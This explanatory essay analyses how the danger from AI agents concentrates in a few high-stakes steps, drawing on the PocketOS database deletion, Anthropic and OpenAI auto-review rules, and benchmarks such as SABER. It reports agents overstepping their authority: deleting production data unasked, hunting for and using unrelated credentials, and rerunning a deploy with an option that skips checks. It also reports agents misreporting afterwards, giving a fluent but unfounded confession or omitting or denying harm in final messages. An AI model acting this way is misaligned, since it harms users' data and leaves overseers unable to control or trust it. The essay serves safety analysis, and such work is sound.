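# How the risk of destructive actions by AI agents concentrates in a few high-stakes steps

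## AI agents, steps and destructive actions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. People now use agents to fix bugs, run cloud servers, answer mail and make payments, and a long job can take hundreds of actions. Most of those actions can do little harm. Opening the wrong file or running a test that fails wastes a few seconds. But agents have deleted company databases and sent large sums to strangers, sometimes with a single command. If only a few actions in a job are dangerous, it might make sense to add a check on those, but if every action is dangerous, the agent itself needs to be better.

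### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent produces only text. The surrounding program turns that text into action by giving the model tools, such as a command line, a mailbox or a payment wallet. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. The program executes the call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next call. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a study that rebuilds reported agent accidents in offline test environments, defines an agent by this loop, in which the model "decides which tools to call and acts on the results".

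Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) built about the simplest agent possible for their experiments in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. It had three tools, for running a statement on a database, listing the database's contents and filing a final report, and it ran for at most 15 turns. Commercial coding agents have more tools and can run for much longer, but they use the same loop.

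A step is one action by an agent, usually one tool call. A trajectory is the sequence of steps and observations (the results that come back) in one attempt at a task. An agent that repeats a task produces a new trajectory, which may differ from the first because a language model's output varies from run to run.

Many agent programs can pause before a step and show a permission prompt, which displays the proposed command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. Users do not always read these prompts closely. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, the programmer Sophie Alpert (2025) admits that she usually approves whatever command comes up, and says she is uneasy when she sees others start their coding agents with a setting that skips the prompts.

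### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what the public knows about the sequence of events comes from a post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

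The agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that its login details were not the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed an API token, which works as a password when one program sends commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know that it also carried authority over everything else in the company's Railway account.

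The agent then sent Railway one request with the token and the volume's identifier. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on. Railway's system deleted it immediately, without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Railway also stored a volume's ordinary backups inside the volume itself, so those were deleted too.

Within ten minutes Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who replied that this should not be possible. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

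In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out and got the data restored within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed the figure, but he counted from when he and Crane were in direct contact, by which time the outage had lasted more than 30 hours. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, credits the recovery to Railway's "disaster backups" rather than to any skill of the agent or PocketOS. Railway keeps these backups at a separate site in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

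Abdelwahab writes that Railway has also added a 48-hour period for undoing volume deletions made through its API, the interface for software. Customers who deleted a volume by hand through the web dashboard already had this period. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and quoted the documentation saying so. In a later thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon reported a fault because volumes stayed visible after deletion, and Railway replied that they were still within the 48-hour period.

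Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the incident differ on token permissions and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full permissions and that customers cannot restrict them. Abdelwahab describes several levels of access, down to a single project, and says that the PocketOS token had the broadest, though he concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also reported that the backups were gone, whereas Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. These two descriptions of the backups conflict less than they seem to, because a customer who sees no backups and gets no answer for 30 hours effectively has no backups.

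Reports also disagree about whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover data from the last few months, which fits Crane's first post, written before the rescue. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), which reproduces Crane's message announcing the recovery, describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Railway says the same. The later version is more credible, because Crane had good reason to contradict Railway if data were still missing, and he instead publicly praised its chief executive.

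The agent's actions in the PocketOS case are well documented, but the reason for them is mostly conjecture. When Crane asked the agent why it did it, it produced what he called a confession, saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules in its instructions. Those rules did forbid destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the rest of the confession deserves less trust than the press gave it. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, for which Crane opened the session log and the rules file on camera, warns that an agent can write a fluent explanation with no causal connection to what happened. ServiceNow sells software for supervising agents, which influences its conclusions, but experiments by Wang and colleagues independently support this one. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which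 one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

### Errors, destructive actions and failed tasks

Agents make mistakes constantly, but the loop lets them correct most of them easily. If a search with the wrong keyword returns nothing useful, the model tries another. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and edits the code again. The credential mismatch at PocketOS was an ordinary problem of this kind. If the agent had stopped there and asked Crane for the right login, nobody outside the company would have heard of it.

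A destructive action causes serious, hard-to-undo loss, exposure or disruption that the user did not ask for. Publishing private files, for example, is exposure: nothing is deleted, but the owner cannot make the information secret again. The PocketOS deletion qualifies even though the data was recovered, because it stopped the work of many small businesses for more than a day and the recovery depended on a copy that Crane did not know about and could not have restored himself.

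How hard a loss is to undo often depends little on the agent. Kaya and colleagues compare the PocketOS case with two others. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026, another coding agent destroyed the production database of the education site DataTalks.Club and its automatic snapshots while moving infrastructure. In all three cases, instructions did not stop the agent, but the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach.

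Their own controlled experiments show the same thing. The researchers gave six small language models tasks with hidden hazards in nine database systems, each in its default configuration, and counted how often original records were permanently lost. This never happened on Apache Cassandra, which by default takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. It happened in 11% of trials on Valkey, although part of that reflects how the researchers had laid out the data. Counting mistakes can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of lasting damage.

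Many destructive actions begin as attempts to help. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use the word "overeager" for actions that go beyond what the user authorised on a harmless task, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting a configuration that the user never mentioned. They treat this as a problem of authorisation, distinct from a lack of capability. PocketOS is a good example, because the agent was competent enough to find a token, work out the right command and execute it, but did not have permission.

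Harm also differs from task failure, which means only that the agent did not achieve what the user wanted. An agent can fail harmlessly or do great damage while completing its task. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of the Replit incident, for example, the user asks the agent to repair a broken search function. The agent edits the code and sensibly runs the project's tests to check the repair. But the tests rebuild a table in a database that the development project shares with the live site, which wipes 1,206 production records, even though the search function may well work afterwards. The models in the study wiped the records in about half of the sessions, but in none of the 15 sessions where the researchers had pointed the tests at a temporary database.

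This pattern is also common outside the laboratory. Of the 72 incidents in the catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was carrying out its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard in its surroundings. The catalogue contains only reported incidents, so the proportion may not hold for all accidents, but these cases show that an agent can complete its task and still cause harm.

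Agents can also fail at tasks without causing harm. In the database experiments by Kaya and colleagues, small models completed at most 26% of ordinary tasks on two of the systems, Apache Kafka and MongoDB, but permanently destroyed original records in no more than 7% of trials. Most of the time they made no progress. Treating the low completion rates as a measure of danger would have greatly overstated the risk from these agents. This distinction matters because researchers have measured task failure over long trajectories much more often than they have measured harm.

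### The uniform model and the question it raises

The simplest way to think about risk over many steps is to give every step the same chance of going wrong. Call that chance p, and assume that the steps are independent, so that what happened at earlier steps does not change the chance at the next one. The first step then passes without error with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all n steps of a trajectory with probability

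(1 − p)^n.

The formula works for any kind of error, such as a failed test or a deleted database, as long as p refers to the same kind throughout. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting destructively at each step, its chance of getting through a 100-step job without a destructive action is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Roughly one job in ten therefore ends in serious damage, even though each step looked very safe.

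This uniform model assumes that every step adds the same risk, so opening a text file early in the job adds as much to the total danger as sending a delete command near the end. The assumption is there to simplify the arithmetic, and later evidence on how agents fail counts against it. If it were true, no step would deserve more attention than any other, and the way to make agents safer would be to lower p at every step.

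We can use the PocketOS trajectory to test the assumption against intuition. The agent first read files and worked in a test environment. At some point it picked up a token with authority over the live system, then sent a request using that token to delete a volume. Did the danger build up evenly over the whole session, or did it lie in those last two or three steps?

The thesis is that most of the risk of serious damage from an agent comes from the few steps that delete data, use credentials, deploy changes or send something externally. Checking those steps can therefore do more to prevent such damage than lowering the agent's average error rate.

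## What makes a state high-stakes

A high-stakes state is a point in a trajectory where an action available to the agent could be destructive. Whatever the agent does next is a high-stakes step, even if it causes no harm. For example, an agent about to delete a folder might notice that the folder belongs to someone else and ask its user instead. Asking is the right choice, and it is still a high-stakes step because the agent could have deleted the folder.

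A destructive action should count as "available" only if the agent has a realistic chance of taking it at that point. An agent with a command line can delete the user's home folder at any moment, so if every possible action counted, almost every state would be high-stakes and the term would be useless. An agent that is reading source code to find a bug is very unlikely to start deleting files. If its next command fails because the disk is full, deleting files becomes an obvious way to continue, and the agent has entered a high-stakes state even though its tools and permissions haven't changed. People will disagree about how likely an action must be to count as realistic, so the number of high-stakes steps in a trajectory, m, is partly a matter of judgement.

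### The same command in different states

Most programmers use the program Git to save versions of their projects, and its command `git push` copies new versions from one computer to a repository elsewhere. If an agent pushes a company's code to the company's private repository, only colleagues can read it, but the same command publishes the code to the world if the repository is public. A list of dangerous commands therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

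According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second model checks risky actions in place of the user when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs in auto mode. The check now includes whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository. GitHub's connector for agents also treats public and private repositories differently. It blocks leaked passwords and keys by default in public repositories, but in private ones only where GitHub's Advanced Security product covers them.

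Another example is `git reset --hard`, which returns a project's files to the last version saved in Git. The command does nothing if there are no unsaved changes, but it can erase an afternoon's work if the programmer hasn't saved it to Git. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code therefore looks for unsaved changes before a command of this kind and shows the result to the checking model.

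Even running a project's tests can be dangerous in the wrong state. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints one coding agent's standing instructions, which list running tests among the local, reversible actions that need no permission. That classification is usually right, but in the Replit reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, the tests wiped production records because the project shared a database with the live site. The benchmark *SABER* (2026) includes a group of tasks built on this pattern, in which the user's request is reasonable in isolation but a README file, a code comment or a configuration file shows that carrying it out would be unsafe.

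The state also includes what the agent has already read. An agent that has seen nothing confidential can't leak much by contacting an outside website, but after it opens a customer file, the same request could carry customer data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a rule based on this idea on recorded agent runs, including 29 in which an attack succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. A rule that required approval for every write would have paused 18 of those actions, while a rule that also considered what the agent had read would have paused all 29. All 11 extra cases depend on the paper's choice to treat fetching a web page as a possible leak, so the result illustrates the effect of history but doesn't show how often it matters.

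The stakes also depend on the user's request, because an action counts as destructive only if the user did not ask for it. A force push overwrites the history in a shared repository. In Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

### Likelihood, severity and reversibility

People who call a step risky may mean that the agent is likely to get it wrong, that an error would do great harm, or that nobody could undo the error. A step can have any one of these properties without the other two.

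An AI agent is likely to make mistakes when it edits code, but a bad edit on a development machine does little harm, and version control can restore the old text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason edits inside the project folder run without a check.

A production feature flag, a switch that turns part of a live service on or off, is an example of high severity alone. Suppose an agent that almost never changes these flags turns off a shop's checkout. An engineer can turn it back on in seconds, but nobody can buy anything until then. The sales lost in the meantime may not come back, so the step isn't safe just because it is easy to undo.

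Closing a browser tab can cause an irreversible but trivial loss. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into a rich text editor that did not save them, closed the tab and tried to recover the text in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Reopening the page and restoring the closed tab both gave an empty editor in all three browsers. The user loses only a few sentences, and an agent that seldom closes tabs will seldom cause this loss.

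A state is high-stakes when a realistic error there would be serious and hard to undo. The likelihood of that error, the conditional error rate p_i, determines how much hazard the step adds. Running a delete command in production is high-stakes even if the agent handles it correctly 999 times in 1,000.

Published measures sometimes combine these quantities. When Anthropic graded the harm in Claude Code sessions, 0 meant a fully reversible local change, 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. Severity and irreversibility rise together on this scale, so neither the checkout outage nor the lost draft fits naturally on it. Anthropic graded authorisation on a separate scale, based on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

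*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores only reversibility. Its program examines tool calls before they run and looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse them. An action with an exact inverse scores highest, one that can only be compensated for, such as a booking that can be cancelled for a fee, scores lower, and an irreversible one scores zero. Some inverses count only if a condition holds in the current state. A sequence of calls gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible call gives the whole sequence a zero. The researchers acknowledge that the score covers neither severity nor authorisation.

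Reversibility is hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second requirement because only Railway's staff could restore the data. A leaked file fails the third, even if backups exist. One of the two researchers, with AI assistance, reviewed their draft ratings for 148 tools. The new ratings matched the drafts for only 75 tools and were stricter for 67. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could reverse the change and who might have seen it.

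### Four classes of high-stakes step

Most high-stakes steps delete something, use credentials, deploy changes or send something outside. Anthropic's engineering article adapts several entries from the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. The company chose them to illustrate what auto mode should block, so they show what such steps look like but not how common they are.

Deleted data or work does not come back when the session ends, and recovering it requires a copy that may not exist. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work within a Git project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A colleague who still has a copy of a deleted branch can upload it again,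 but work that existed only on the server may be gone.

Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that give access to other systems. An agent can exceed the limits of its task by using the wrong one, or give other people access by copying one to the wrong place. The exposure lasts until the credential expires or someone revokes it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, warns that stopping a task may not invalidate a token already issued to another service. In the incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching the machine's settings and configuration files for other tokens. The PocketOS agent got its access in a similar way. In another case, Anthropic staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and auto mode caught it trying to use a role with full control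 of the cloud account.

Deployment puts new code or settings into a live system, where a fault can stop the service or corrupt the records of everyone who uses it. The system keeps running the faulty version after the agent has finished, and returning to the old version does not undo the harm to customers in the meantime. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent's deploy command failed an automatic check, and the agent reran the command with an option that skips such checks.

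External communication can reveal confidential information, lose money, or commit the user to something. A recipient may read or copy a message before the sender deletes it. In Anthropic's example, the agent prepared a command to post a script to GitHub Gist, a code-sharing site, so that it could share the script for debugging. Nothing in the task established that the script was safe to share with outsiders.

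This fourth class has to include payments and agreements. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract.

### Comparison with published rules

Anthropic's article sorts more than twenty default block rules into four groups. OpenAI's security guide names the boundaries at which companies should require approval, and its *Auto-review* describes what an automatic reviewer should block in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives examples of operations that need strict approval.

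| Class | Anthropic's rule group | OpenAI's criteria | AWS's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Destroy or exfiltrate | Destructive actions that risk irreversible damage | Data deletion |
| Credentials | Cross trust boundaries | Probing for credentials | None |
| Deployment | Bypass review or affect others | Production changes | None |
| External communication | Destroy or exfiltrate; cross trust boundaries | Private data sent to untrusted destinations; external or financial actions | External communications; financial transactions |
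| No matching class | Degrade security posture | Broad or persistent security weakening | None |

The lists agree most on deletion and external communication. They disagree partly because the four classes are based on what the agent does, while Anthropic's groups are based on what makes the action wrong. For example, a deployment falls into Anthropic's last group because it skips review or affects other people.

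The four classes do not fully cover the last row of the table. An agent that turns off logging or installs a permanent login key has not necessarily deleted, deployed or sent anything, yet both companies want such actions stopped. The classes also leave out running untrusted code, which *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes among the actions that Codex's reviewer should block. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists nine types of risk for coding agents, with separate types for untrusted code, unsafe dependencies (outside software that a project relies on) and weakened security controls. The list draws partly on Anthropic's policy, so it is not independent support for that policy, but it also draws on problem reports from users of Claude Code and Codex.

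All of these lists depend on context. AWS considers the kind of action and its target along with signals at the time of the request, such as the request's frequency and recent anomalies. Codex's reviewer, as Trębacz and colleagues describe it, considers the user's intent, the environment and the likely impact, and may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. The rules also change over time. Anthropic's engineering article lists pushing directly to a project's main branch among the things auto mode blocks, but according to its current documentation, auto mode allows this by default, subject to checks on what the push contains.

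### Mutating steps and hard steps

A mutating step changes the agent's environment. Most changes are harmless, such as creating a temporary file, editing a draft or adding a row to a test database. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has one label for whether a tool changes anything and another for whether the change is destructive. OpenAI's Codex always asks for approval when a tool has the destructive label. But the label is set for the tool, not for each use of it, so a tool for pushing code has the same label whether the destination is private or public.

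A step can also be high-stakes without changing the environment. Fetching a web page looks like a read-only step, but if the address contains a customer's details, the request sends those details to whoever runs the site. Checking every step that changes the environment would therefore interrupt a lot of safe work and still miss some leaks.

A hard step is one the agent often gets wrong. Researchers who study failed tasks usually look for a related kind of step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines the critical error step as the earliest step where a correction, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) located the comparable step in 47 failed coding trajectories. The agent was reading something in 81% of cases and editing a file in only 6%. It typically lost the task early, while still exploring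 the code.

Those agents failed to solve programming problems, and the study did not measure destruction. Still, its results are a reason not to identify high-stakes steps by where agents fail most. An agent that misreads a source file can fail its task without harming anything. A delete command may be easy to get right, but a mistake in one could be disastrous.

### Hard cases

Reading a credential does no harm by itself, but it can make a destructive action possible later. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the volume without the token it found. Reading is therefore an enabling step, and the hazard is best counted at the step where the agent uses the credential, since counting it at both would exaggerate the total. A gate can still stop the earlier step. Anthropic's defaults let Claude Code read the project's own file of settings and passwords and send each credential to the service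 it belongs to, but block it from printing a live token into the session's transcript, because that creates another copy that someone else may read. Turning off logging is also an enabling step, since it makes later harm harder to see.

A script that an agent writes now and runs later normally becomes dangerous when it runs. The state at that point includes the script's contents, even if the command only names the file. Anthropic's check therefore examines what the agent wrote into a script before letting the agent run it.

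Sometimes the agent never runs the script itself. Many projects have automatic pipelines that test and deploy whatever programmers submit, so the agent's last chance to avoid harm may come when it submits the change. Anthropic's rules block a submission that would send secrets elsewhere when a pipeline runs it, even if the submission does not start the pipeline. A useful test is OpenAI's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. By this test, writing a script is not yet a high-stakes step if a person must review it before it runs, but submitting it is high-stakes if it will reach the live system without any further check.

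Bulk operations are harder to classify. Deleting one temporary file is usually harmless, while deleting every file that matches a pattern may remove something another program needs. If one command deletes them all, the definition still applies, because that single step has a large effect. Anthropic's defaults let Claude Code delete the exact computing jobs it created in the same session, but block a command that selects jobs by a shared label and could include other people's jobs. Anthropic also reports that Claude once tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

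But an agent could also issue 2,000 separate commands that each delete one pod. No single command would look destructive, and any cutoff for where the danger begins, such as the 50th or the 500th command, would be arbitrary. The definition can treat the accumulated damage as part of the state, so that each deletion raises the stakes of the next. However, a gate that checks each command in isolation cannot apply the definition this way. It needs a running count, and AWS uses a simple version of one when it treats request frequency as a signal.

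A reversible change may become permanent if nobody notices it in time. Railway's 48-hour period for undoing a deletion doesn't help a customer who discovers the loss on the third day. Undoing a change can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a database table, added a row to it, and then undid the creation by deleting the table. This returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. In their file experiments, restoring a saved copy likewise erased every later edit.

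Some harm leaves almost no trace where the user would look. Feng and colleagues describe a malicious software package that sends out passwords during installation. The agent's record may contain only an ordinary install command and a success message, while the evidence is on the attacker's server. OpenAI therefore asks security teams which outcomes would be hard to detect afterwards, as well as which are irreversible. How hard a change is to undo depends on how soon someone is likely to notice it, so one that an engineer could reverse in a minute can still be high-stakes if nobody is likely to look for a month.

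## How much of the risk sits in a few steps

To find out how much of the risk is concentrated in high-stakes steps, researchers would have to measure three things in ordinary agent work: how often high-stakes states come up, how often agents act destructively inside and outside those states, and how much loss each destructive action causes. Published studies usually measure only one of these at a time, and with different agents.

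### What a measurement would need

The hazard of a step is the chance that the agent acts destructively there, given that it has not done so earlier. When these chances are small, their sum over a trajectory closely approximates the total hazard. The concentration share, s, is the fraction of the total hazard that comes from the high-stakes steps.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, one of them high-stakes, and acts destructively at that step 1% of the time. If each of the other 99 steps has a one-in-100,000 chance of a destructive action, together they add about 0.1%, and the high-stakes step's share of the risk, s, is about 91%. If their chance is one in 10,000, they add about 1%, and s falls to about 50%. The difference comes entirely from the rate of destructive actions on ordinary steps, which is so low that measuring it would take a very large sample.

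The share s also counts all destructive actions equally, so the loss per error matters too. If 90% of destructive actions happen at high-stakes steps but the other 10% do much more damage each, checking the high-stakes steps will prevent much less than 90% of the damage.

Researchers also have to label the high-stakes states before they know what happened. A command that wiped a database looks dangerous in hindsight, so anyone who labels steps afterwards will label every destructive step as high-stakes, which makes s 100% for any agent. Labelling every step as high-stakes also makes s 100%. The claim is testable only if the labels depend on the state alone and cover a small part of the trajectory.

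### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best figure on how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents, and had Claude assess each call in context. Claude judged 0.8% of the calls (about 8,000) to be irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer.

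Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each cluster. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2, automatic meeting reminders 1.7 and routine health checks on computer systems 1.1.

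These scores describe how bad an error would be, so they are rough evidence about loss, but they don't measure how often the agents made errors. Anthropic also warns that the scores are more useful for comparing actions than on their own. An average can hide a lot of variation. For example, one deployment in a cluster may correct a spelling mistake while another changes how a shop charges its customers.

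The 0.8% figure is also a frequency, so it doesn't measure what share of the harm comes from those actions. An agent that sends 1,000 correct invoices adds 1,000 irreversible actions to the count but does no harm. If 0.8% of steps carry half of the hazard, the agent must be about 124 times as likely to act destructively at one of them as at any other step. If they carry 90%, it must be more than 1,100 times as likely. Ratios that large are plausible, because reading a source file can hardly destroy anything, but they can't be tested with Anthropic's data.

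Counting irreversible actions is also a poor way to count high-stakes steps. Most e-mails to customers are irreversible but harmless, while some reversible actions, like turning off a shop's checkout, are expensive. The count also leaves out high-stakes steps at which the agent asked its user instead of acting, because Claude judged only the actions that agents took.

Anthropic couldn't reliably link separate API calls into sessions, so it couldn't measure m, the number of high-stakes steps in a trajectory. One in 125 is an average over very different agents. A customer service agent might send messages all day, while dozens of coding sessions might include no irreversible actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and because Anthropic sampled calls rather than jobs, agents that repeatedly edit files have a large effect on the average. The share could be much higher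 for agents that work in finance or sales.

Two other limits affect the number. Claude graded the sampled calls, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading them, although Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could. Anthropic also can't tell real actions from simulated ones. It does not know whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The cluster with the highest risk score, 6.0, consisted of code that was disguised as normal software features but stole API keys, which would be consistent with a security test.

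Cursor's account of its auto-review system is weaker evidence that risk is concentrated in a few steps. Cursor, whose agent deleted the PocketOS volume, says that only a small share of agent actions need review by its classifier, the model that decides whether to allow them. But lists of approved commands and a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access) already cover many of the other actions, so the share depends on Cursor's settings as well as on how dangerous the actions are.

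### Mutating steps and task failure

*SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon, is the most direct comparison of different kinds of step. SABER is the safeguard they designed, and is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. They used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop, to study whether all of an agent's actions contribute equally to failure. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings or orders, and changes them in a database. Mutating steps, the ones that change something, made up 14% to 18% of all steps.

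For each task the researchers took a reference trajectory that succeeds and compared it with the agent's. The mutating distance is the difference between their numbers of mutating steps:

d_mut = |M(agent) − M(reference)|,

where M counts the mutating steps in a trajectory. If the reference makes two changes and the agent makes three, the distance is 1, and it is also 1 if the agent makes only one. The non-mutating distance compares the numbers of other steps, such as lookups, in the same way.

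The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of success change when one distance grows by 1 and the other stays the same. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. The table shows the number that the odds are multiplied by for each extra deviation.

| Model | Domain | Mutating deviation | Non-mutating deviation | Runs |
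|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 0.04 | 0.81 | 297 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 0.08 | 0.91 | 690 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 0.13 | 0.96 | 297 |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 0.35 | 0.99 | 690 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 0.09 | 0.89 | 297 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 0.45 | 0.98 | 345 |

Take a group of airline tasks on which Claude would succeed 80% of the time. One mutating deviation multiplies the odds by 0.04 and brings the success rate down to about 14%. One non-mutating deviation brings it down only to about 76%. The effect of mutating deviations was statistically significant in all six rows, and that of non-mutating deviations in three. (The paper's abstract attaches the largest effects to the wrong domains. The factors above come from its regression table.)

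Comparing one change with one lookup slightly exaggerates the contrast, because a trajectory contains about five non-mutating steps, such as lookups, for every change. Five non-mutating deviations would multiply Claude's odds on airline tasks by about 0.35, a noticeable effect but far weaker than that of a single mutating deviation.

A more serious problem is that much of the result follows from how τ-Bench scores a run. The benchmark scores success mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one, and only mutating steps can change the database. An unnecessary refund therefore almost guarantees failure, while unnecessary lookups leave the database as it was. A lookup can still cause failure by misleading the agent into a wrong change, but the regression links that failure to the change, so it can't show where the mistake began.

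The mutating distance also depends only on how many changes an agent makes, not on what they are. It therefore misses an obvious kind of destructive action. An agent that cancels the wrong customer's booking has a distance of zero, because it made as many changes as one that cancels the right booking. The measure counts harmless omissions too, such as never making a booking the customer wanted, which gives a distance of 1.

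Some of the reference solutions were also wrong. The researchers estimated that errors in the benchmark limited the achievable success rate to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. In one airline task, the reference solution gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. An agent that followed the policy would have made one change fewer than the reference solution and been marked as failing. Cuadron and colleagues published a corrected version, but their regression table is labelled with the original benchmark, so some of the deviations in it may have been correct behaviour.

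Even with perfect references, the regression would measure task failure. A wrongly cancelled flight, a refund to the wrong gift card and a booking that the agent never made each count as one failed task, although only the cancellation is clearly destructive. The study doesn't estimate s, but it does show that about one step in six can directly alter the outcome that the benchmark scores, and that errors in the number of those steps predict failure very well.

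### Confirming only the changes

If failures depend on mutating steps, intervening at those steps alone should raise the success rate. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that intervenes there. Before the agent makes a change, a second model describes the change in plain language and asks the user, played by Claude Sonnet 4, to confirm it. The second model also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and condenses the older parts of the conversation so that outdated details do not mislead the agent.

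On the corrected airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose from 58.5% to 78.2%, Claude's from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. The researchers tested the three models on the original and corrected versions of the airline and retail tasks, and success rates rose in ten of the twelve comparisons. They fell by less than 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5 on the original retail tasks and for Claude on the corrected ones.

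Since the safeguard combines three mechanisms, the researchers also switched some of them off, using Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected tasks.

| Domain | No safeguard | Reminder only | Confirmation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 58.0% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.7% |
| Retail | 66.9% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 77.7% |

Confirmation by itself seems to add about 11 points on airline tasks and 14 on retail tasks. But on retail tasks, using both mechanisms worked less well than using either one alone. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of condensing old conversation. The researchers write that condensing was active in all settings, but their retail baseline of 66.9% matches the figure they report elsewhere for an agent without the safeguard. If the baseline ran without condensing, every gain in the table includes the effect of condensing.

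These gains are weak evidence that risk is concentrated in a few steps, because the experiment had no comparison group in which the user confirmed an equal number of lookups or randomly chosen steps. Asking for confirmation gives the user another chance to explain what they want, which might help at other steps too. The reminder worked as well as confirmation without checking anything, which suggests that the agents were no longer taking the rules into account by the time they acted. Nobody tested whether a reminder at a different point would have worked equally well.

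### Harm in staged situations

Researchers usually measure harm by building situations that contain a hazard and recording how often agents cause damage. This gives a conditional rate, the chance of harm given that the hazard is present.

The benchmark *SABER*, by Hu, Tang and colleagues, contains 716 such tasks. Each places an agent in an isolated copy of a software project, where its commands run and have lasting effects. In 289 tasks the project's files or tool outputs contain malicious instructions, and in 186 the agent can carry out a reasonable request in a safe or a risky way. In the remaining 241, the project's own files warn against doing what the user asks.

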